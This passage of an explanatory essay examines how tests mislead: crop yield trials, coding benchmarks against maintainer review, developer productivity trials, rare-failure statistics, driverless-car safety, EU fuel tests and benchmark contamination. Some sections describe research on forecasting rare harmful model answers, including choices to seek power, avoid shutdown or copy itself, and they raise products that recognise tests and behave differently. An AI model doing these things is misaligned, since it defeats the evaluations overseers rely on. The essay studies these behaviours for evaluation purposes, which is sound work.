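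2. They put the six highest-yielding versions through expanded field tests, where the gains ranged from 186 to 302 kilograms per hectare.
3. They chose two of the six because the inserted DNA was complete, and bred them into elite lines.
4. From 2014 to 2017 they compared 48 hybrids with unmodified controls at 58 locations.

If the gene had no effect, about 26 of the 52 versions should have beaten the control in the first step. Instead, 46 did, which is strong evidence of a real effect unless the versions shared control plots that happened to do badly. The expanded tests gave the researchers new data on the six winners, without the luck that had helped these versions win. The researchers did not choose the final two by yield, so that choice added no further bias from selecting lucky results.

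The two versions beat their controls at 79% and 78% of the locations. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues put the gain at around 2%, counting the 58 locations as combinations of place and year. Most of these sites yielded about 10 to 18 tonnes per hectare, and 2% of the midpoint, 14 tonnes, is 280 kilograms, which is within the range from the expanded tests. A well-replicated trial of a few candidates therefore predicted the size of the gain in much larger trials quite well.

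All of the researchers worked for Corteva, and company trials still don't fully reproduce the conditions on ordinary farms. The European Food Safety Authority has since assessed one of the two versions, but its *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 for food and feed uses* concerns safety and includes no independent test of yield.

### Soybeans in two seasons

Leaves in full sun protect themselves by releasing excess energy as heat, and they keep doing this for some minutes after a shadow falls on them, when they could use the light. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues cite, among other studies, *Soybean photosynthesis and crop yield are improved by accelerating recovery from photoprotection*, in which De Souza, Burgess and colleagues (2022) added three genes to soybean plants that make their leaves adjust faster.

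In the 2020 field trial in Illinois, five of the eight modified lines yielded significantly more seed than unmodified soybeans. Those five gained 24.5% on average, and the best line gained 33%. The average gain across all eight lines was lower, although none yielded less than the control. In 2021 the researchers found no significant gain in yield.

Leaf measurements, the proxy in this case, were better in both years. The modified leaves adjusted faster to shade, and their photosynthesis in fluctuating light was 1% to 10% more efficient. De Souza and colleagues attribute the missing yield gain to the weather. A storm flattened the crop just before the seeds filled, leaving many leaves in permanent shade, and passing clouds produced 20% fewer of the light changes that the plants could benefit from. The modified plants still had 13% more pods at harvest, which supports this explanation. However,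 two seasons are too few to distinguish a real effect that depends on weather from a lucky first year. A poor first-year result for the control that all five lines shared could explain why they did well together, though luck in one line could not.

*Evaluating the Combined Effects of Elevated [CO2] and Accelerated NPQ Relaxation* (Singh, De Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate small trial of the line that had gained 33%. The line produced no more seed or biomass than the control, either in normal air or with added carbon dioxide. Researchers should expect a line selected for an outstanding result to do less well in later trials. But this trial also took place in the summer of 2021, so it does not show how the line would do in a third season. Singh and colleagues also cite work in other species, where the same approach increased biomass in tobacco but reduced biomass or yield in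 potato, creeping bentgrass and the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*.

In *Comment on Soybean photosynthesis and crop yield*, published in *Science*, Sinclair, Specht and colleagues (2023) disputed the soybean team's claim of a major yield increase. The team replied in *Response to Comments on Soybean photosynthesis and crop yield* (De Souza, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) that the critics were wrong to assert that better photosynthesis cannot improve yields and that only one trial design can prove a genetic gain.

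That reply does not address the article by Khaipho-Burch and colleagues, which appeared seven months later. Khaipho-Burch had already criticised the soybean trial on Twitter, though, and Steven Burgess, one of its authors, responded there. According to the blog post *So are soybeans sorted or not?*, he called the criticism valid and described the paper as a proof of principle. Other people objected that large trials cost too much to be required for publication. That is a fair argument for publishing small trials, but it is not a reason for farmers to expect a gain of 24.5%.

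### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The same two causes can inflate the scores of AI models that write software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automatic tests determine whether it passes. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the main code, and they also care about readability and the project's conventions.

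METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well the proxy matches maintainers' decisions (METR, 2026). It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models as they would in ordinary work, without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's problems, and 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests.

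Maintainers sometimes disagree about whether code is good enough to merge, so METR also asked them to review 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' average score was still 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The baseline of 68% comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, and METR's intervals do not account for this uncertainty. Even if the true baseline were 55%, the gap would be more than 15 points.

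The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. Acceptance did not always rise as much as the benchmark score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and the newer Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of the newer model's patches. Most of the improvement was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that passed them but were badly written.

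Unlike in an ordinary review, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. OpenAI points out that some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, so the benchmark can also underrate models.

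Selection probably explains much less of the gap than the proxy does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly to choose which version of a model to release. If a model solves 60% of problems on average, its score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If a developer tried 20 equally good versions, the best score would be about 4 points too high. In practice the excess would be smaller, because all the versions attempt the same problems and so share some of their luck. The developer could remove the excess by testing the chosen version on new problems, but even thousands of new problems would not close the gap with the maintainers if they were scored by the same automatic tests.

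### Trials with experienced developers

Even an accepted patch does not show how much time a developer saves by using AI. METR measured this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had made them faster.

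The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. AI slowed these developers down, the opposite of what someone might have inferred from those scores.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but considers them unreliable:

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
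|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the later trial, selection probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

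Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time for 70% of tasks by 10% but halves it for the other 30%, which developers hold back from the trial. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 22%, but the trial records only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this pattern in METR's data. The estimated speed-up was 6% across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

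METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It also found that some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. The first trial is therefore good evidence of how the tools of early 2025 affected experienced developers, but a poor guide to the effect of later tools.

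### From lines of code to released software

Developers may complete individual tasks faster without producing much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

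| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A manager who used commits to predict releases would have correctly predicted an increase but overestimated it sixfold.

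Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (0.5·A⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinitely large raises it by only 26%, because human effort has not changed. The limit would rise if AI also took over part of the reviewing.

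A release is itself a proxy for software that people use. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data do not show whether the apps were worse or people needed more time to discover them.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, so these results are less reliable than those of a randomised trial. The researchers checked that adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends before adoption, and applied the same method to coding tools without AI as a control. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and their data mostly miss programs that companies write for their own use.

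Output may have grown more at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that researchers' total output there has therefore more than doubled, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Merged code is a better proxy for output than lines written, because it has at least passed the company's own checks. But the maintainers in METR's study rejected many working patches, which makes Kwa's assumption about quality questionable.

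### What benchmarks predict well

Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public results for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two underlying numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they had in common. The researchers could predict a model's other scores from its results on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a median error of 3.9 points. When they predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data from before each release, the median error was 4.8 points.

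The method also put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order on a given benchmark, allowing a margin of five points in the true scores. A developer could therefore skip many expensive tests and still roughly predict their results. A buyer could use a few scores to discard clearly weak models before trying the rest on real work.

These claims are weaker than a claim to predict performance in the field. Most benchmarks give a model a tidy problem and score the answer by a fixed rule, so their results can agree with each other because the benchmarks all differ from real use in the same ways. Results from Groeger and Murphy's two driving simulators likewise matched each other much more closely than they matched results on the road.

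Even from a correct ranking, like that of the three pumps, a buyer could not work out how much work a model will save. The ranking is also least reliable among models with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer has to choose between. In METR's comparison, GPT-5 passed the automatic tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found from the maintainers' reviews that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality.

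## Rare failures and the size of a trial

A trial can measure the right outcome with the right users and still be too small to detect rare failures. Every yield trial produces a yield to measure, but a dangerous failure may happen only once in a million uses. A developer whose trial recorded no failures still has to work out how common failures could be.

### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the chance that an AI model fails in one conversation, and suppose that failures are independent of one another. The chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

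(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper limit on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure.

Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations without a failure and then releases the model, and users hold 100 million conversations with it. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per million, so the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300 failures in those 100 million conversations.

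A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million conversations (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000). Over 100 million conversations after release, it would happen about ten times.

A test that finds a few failures gives a limit of the same kind:

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
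| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to ask how long a product will keep working. If an observer starts with no information about a product and it then runs for a time T without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is T/(T + t). It therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. In the example above, the chance that the next 100 million conversations are all clean is 1/101, or about 1%. An observer with good reasons to trust the model would give a higher figure, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

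### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini think the requirement people quote most often is the one for civil airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would have to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. One failure would also be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

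Repairing faults as they appear improves the software, but with diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. This estimate rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply add the test time from before a repair to the test time after it.

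Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program's repairs and calculated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. Finding the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years.

Testing is easier when a system can run much faster in a test than in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could show that it meets the same standard. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs per second, so this approach saves no time. Developers can test AI models faster than aircraft because they can run thousands of copies at once. But a person or another model has to judge each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

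These results apply to extreme reliability requirements. For modest ones, Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can often predict reliability accurately from tests if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They cite industrial predictions that later operation confirmed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

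A developer's record with earlier products adds only limited evidence about the next one. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and an observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still about 8%.

### Driverless cars before and after release

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. More ambitious goals require much more driving:

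| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Detect a rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Developers almost always had a trained operator at the wheel, ready to take over, so the crash count also depended on how well the operators performed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough.

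Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined its first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is about 3 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. The difference was large enough to detect over so few miles.

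A later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Its main results, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. By March 2026, according to EVwire, Waymo had counted more than 220 million miles. It reported 45 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 48 expected for human drivers. From the table of limits above, 3 crashes in 220 million miles give an upper limit of about 0.035 per million miles, roughly a sixth of the human rate of 0.21 that Waymo uses for comparison.

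This is strong evidence about injuries, although most of it comes from Waymo. Streetsblog (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. The institute's figures for all crashes varied more, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, possibly because of inconsistent police reporting.

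Injury crash rates in early driverless service also predicted the rates in later, much larger service well. Kusano and colleagues found an 85% reduction in injury crashes, and the company's figure after about 30 times as many miles was 82%.

The same record is weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death, so driverless cars could match that result without being safer. Over 220 million miles, the human drivers' chance would be 9%, still above the 5% needed for 95% confidence. If driverless cars reduce deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer than people. Two or fewer deaths over that distance would be sufficient evidence, and the cars would have an 87% chance of that result.

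The national death rate is also only a rough standard for taxis in a few cities, because crash rates vary by city. In Waymo's comparison, the human rate of serious crashes ranges from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo at one stage left Atlanta out of its city comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. The mileage argument also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini points out in a quotation in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Each software update or new city therefore makes past mileage a weaker guide to future risk.

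### Plant trials with few sites and years

As in yield trials, growing more plants at one site does not make up for having few sites or years. This matters most when testing whether a crop could spread. Parker and Kareiva (1996), in *Assessing the Risks of Invasion for Genetically-Engineered Plants*, describe the concern that modified crops might become invasive or make existing weeds worse. In a companion paper that year, Kareiva, Parker and Pascual used field data on modified canola and found that testing at only a few sites over a few years could give a misleading picture of the crop's ability to invade.

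Suppose a plant spreads only in unusually favourable years, and researchers see no spread in a three-year trial. With n = 3, the exact form of the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, so the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only the possibility that such years make up more than that share of all years. If one year in ten is favourable, a three-year trial has a 73% chance of including none, and researchers would need 29 years to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

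If favourable conditions arose independently at each site, three sites over three years would count as nine trials, and the chance of missing a one-in-ten event would fall to 39%. When a wet spring affects every site at once, extra sites reduce that chance much less.

In *Genetically Engineered Organisms and the Environment*, a position paper of the Ecological Society of America, Snow, Andow and colleagues (2005) question whether small experiments can adequately describe how modified organisms differ from ordinary ones. They warn that monitoring after release may detect risks that were not evident in small pre-release trials. They also note that strict confinement is often impossible after a large release, so the release may not be reversible if a risk is discovered late. They therefore recommend preventing large releases when too little is known about the possible risks.

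Their position still leaves a use for small trials, because even a short one would probably show if a modified plant invaded readily everywhere. Participants in the workshop summarised by the National Research Council suggested larger experiments, up to whole landscapes, and studying escaped or already approved organisms. They also proposed large contained facilities that imitate natural habitats, especially for aquatic animals.

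### Stress tests and oversampling

Engineers can make a rare failure more common by increasing the stress on a product. Suppose a bearing's life halves with every 10°C rise in temperature. Bearings that run 60°C hotter than normal will wear out 64 times as fast, so a one-month test represents more than five years of use. The calculation fails if the heat causes a different kind of damage, such as melting a seal that would have lasted for decades in service.

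Software usually has no comparable stress level that testers can adjust. Littlewood and Strigini explain that it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and that no measure of stress reliably relates one environment to another. They consider stress testing useful for finding software faults but poor for estimating how often those faults will cause failures.

The same distinction applies to AI models. A tester can search for prompts that make a model misbehave, or retrain the model to bring out the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that with such a search the tester may find a failure too rare to occur in use, or miss a common one by looking in the wrong place.

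Another approach is to test dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. Each failure in the test counts with a weight:

weight = share of such cases in real use / share of such cases in the test

Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 of these. A tester instead includes 100,000 of them, a tenth of the sample, and finds 20 failures. Without a correction, the tester would predict 2,000 failures in 100 million real conversations. Each failure should be weighted by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, which reduces the prediction to 2.

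If none of the 100,000 dangerous test conversations produces a failure, the upper limit on their failure rate is 3 per 100,000. Only 10,000 of the 100 million real conversations are of this kind, so they would produce at most about 0.3 failures. For the rest of the real conversations, the upper limit is still more than 300 failures, even if the other 900,000 test conversations are also clean. Oversampling therefore works very well when the tester knows in advance where a failure would occur, but doesn't help when it could occur anywhere.

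The correction is also only as accurate as the estimate of how common the dangerous cases are. If they actually make up one conversation in 1,000, the prediction should have been 20 failures rather than 2.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the hundredth attempt, because AI models usually choose their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, use this randomness to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and use these measurements to estimate how high the probability will be for the worst queries in a much larger set.

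The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
3. Convert each p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = a·s + b, to the ten highest scores. Here 1/n is the share of queries with a score at least that high.
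4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that their distribution approaches the Gumbel shape, for which the relation in step 3 is approximately a straight line. −ln p for the worst queries then shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

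An invented example with a factor of two-thirds shows the effect. A tester measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who ran 1,000 queries and sampled one answer to each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. But the measured probabilities suggest that 100,000 queries from users will include at least one with a 1-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer.

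Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model generated up to 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the results for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with what those sets showed. Their alternative method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, without giving special weight to the highest. Converting their average errors from a logarithmic scale gives these typical ratio errors:

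| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |

The extreme-value method was much better, but its average error of 50-fold is still large. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even errors by a large factor could be too small in absolute terms to matter. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors were more often cautious.

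Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence or keyword, which is a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed one half.

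The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When the sample contained no case in which a bad choice was the likelier one, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast in such cases. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in open-ended work.

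All of these forecasts predict the results of larger contained tests. Those tests used at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the samples, drawn from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to millions or billions of queries, but they could not afford to check. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

### Dependence, new conditions and unlisted failures

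When failures depend on each other, a test has fewer independent trials than its size suggests. Suppose the million clean conversations came from 10,000 templates with minor changes of wording, and each template either always causes a failure or never does. The developer has then run only 10,000 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per 10,000 instead of 3 per million, and 100 million varied conversations could contain 30,000 failures. The line that Jones and colleagues fit would also be less reliable, since the ten highest scores might all come from one template.

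Dependence between failures also weakens backup systems. Suppose a model and a separate filter each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But suppose they failed only on the hardest 1% of inputs, each independently failing on a tenth of those. Each would still fail on one input in 1,000, but both would fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team.

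A change in conditions can make even a very large sample irrelevant. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test did not include, the test sets no limit on failures among them. A failure rate of one in 1,000 in that group would mean 1,000 failures in 100 million conversations overall, more than three times the limit the developer calculated. Replaying a large sample of past conversations, as OpenAI does for its forecasts, reduces this problem but can't include uses that a new model first makes possible. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

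Testers can also count only the failures they recognise. If they notice half of them, a clean test of n conversations gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If they do not know that a type of failure exists, they notice none, and a clean test of any size gives no upper limit on its rate. Jones and colleagues had to specify each behaviour before they could forecast it, and a tester who oversamples dangerous cases has to know which cases are dangerous.

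In western Canada, for example, modified canola plants that escaped from fields of different herbicide-tolerant varieties have crossed and produced offspring that tolerate more than one herbicide. A trial of a single variety could not have shown this, however many plants it contained.

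## Products tuned to a test or able to recognise it

A product can do better in tests than in service because of the tests themselves, and a larger trial doesn't fix this. Engineers can tune the product to a test's known conditions. The product can also have had prior exposure to the test's content, like a student who has already seen the exam paper, or it can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

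A tester can distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time. A tuned product does worse when the conditions change, for example when a car has to go faster or start in colder weather. A product previously exposed to the test questions does worse on new questions of the same kind. A product that recognises tests does worse when the tester disguises the same trial as ordinary use. All three can arise without dishonesty; mosquito colonies, for instance, become tuned to cage tests unintentionally as they adapt to captivity.

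### Fuel consumption of European cars

In the European Union, a car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions come from a standard laboratory test. The EU has set manufacturers CO2 targets for their new cars since 2009, and it judges compliance by the laboratory values. Manufacturers therefore know the test conditions in advance and have a strong reason to do well on the test.

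For more than a decade, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions, which is the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official value. Its data from before 2021 come mainly from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel and mileage. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* that under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016.

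An unrealistic test alone would produce a roughly constant gap, so either the cars or the way people drove them must also have changed. Figures for 2018 help to separate the two. The EU was replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which it had designed to represent real driving better. For cars registered that year, ICCT found a gap of 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. Driving habits can't have differed that much within one year, so most of the gap came from the old test and the way manufacturers met it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap manufacturers created deliberately, since some technologies happen to save more fuel in a gentle test than on a motorway.

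| Cars, by year of registration | Official test | Gap in drivers' records | Gap in on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel, 2001 | Old | 4% | |
| Petrol and diesel, 2016 | Old | 37% | |
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | Old | 33% | |
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | New | 8% | |
| Petrol and diesel, 2021–2023 | New | 11–12% | 18–19% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | New | | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | New | | 401% |

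The petrol and diesel rows include hybrids that cannot be plugged in. The last column comes from meters that new cars with combustion engines have had to carry since 2021. Díaz and colleagues, who analysed readings from about 7.8 million cars, think the website understates the average gap because its data include too few company cars. The meter data are weakest for 2023, when they covered 13% of new cars.

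The new test removed most of the gap, but the remaining gap still grew, as ICCT (2019) had warned. ICCT (2016) was too pessimistic in forecasting a gap of about 30% by 2020 if the EU introduced the new test on time. The gap for cars registered in 2021 was 18% even by the meter readings.

A growing gap matters because it means official figures overstate progress. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier edition of the same study, reports that official emissions, converted to the old test's scale, fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8%. Between 2018 and 2022, under the new test, official values fell by 7.3% and on-road values by 2.3%. Official values correctly showed that emissions were falling but overstated the fall about threefold in both periods, so the new test seems not to have improved on the old one in this respect.

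### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, so its official value depends on how much of the distance regulators assume it will cover on electricity. If u is that share and E is the car's emissions when the engine does the work, then

average emissions = (1 − u)·E

Suppose regulators assume that a plug-in hybrid covers 85% of its distance on electricity, but drivers achieve 25%. The car then emits 5 times its official value (0.75/0.15). If regulators had assumed 40%, it would emit only 1.25 times that value. An optimistic assumption therefore causes the largest error when the assumed share is high.

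Díaz and colleagues attribute most of the plug-in gap to this assumption. For diesel plug-ins, the gap reached about 740% in 2023. Alvarez (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit SIX TIMES more CO2 than official EU tests claim*, reports that the 220,000 plug-in hybrids in a later analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests. Testers in the medical studies made a similar error by leaving out what ordinary users do.

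Regulators can correct the assumption without changing the laboratory test. EU law already provides for lower assumed electric shares by 2028. The German research institute Öko-Institut says these changes will reduce the gap significantly but not close it.

The EU also requires national authorities to check official values by testing cars already in use, as the European Commission explains. These checks should catch a manufacturer whose production cars do worse in the laboratory than the approved car, but they would miss a car that repeats its good laboratory result and still burns more fuel on the road. The on-board meters are more informative for that reason.

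### Coding problems that models had already seen

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of public text and code, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that METR compared with maintainers' decisions, is especially vulnerable because anyone can read the original fixes to its 500 problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised the problems, varying the prompts over 15 turns for each one. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. OpenAI doesn't say for how many, so the audit shows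 that the models had been exposed to some of the problems but not how much this raised their scores.

The audit also found a fault that lowers scores. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name not mentioned in the description, and so rejected working code. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

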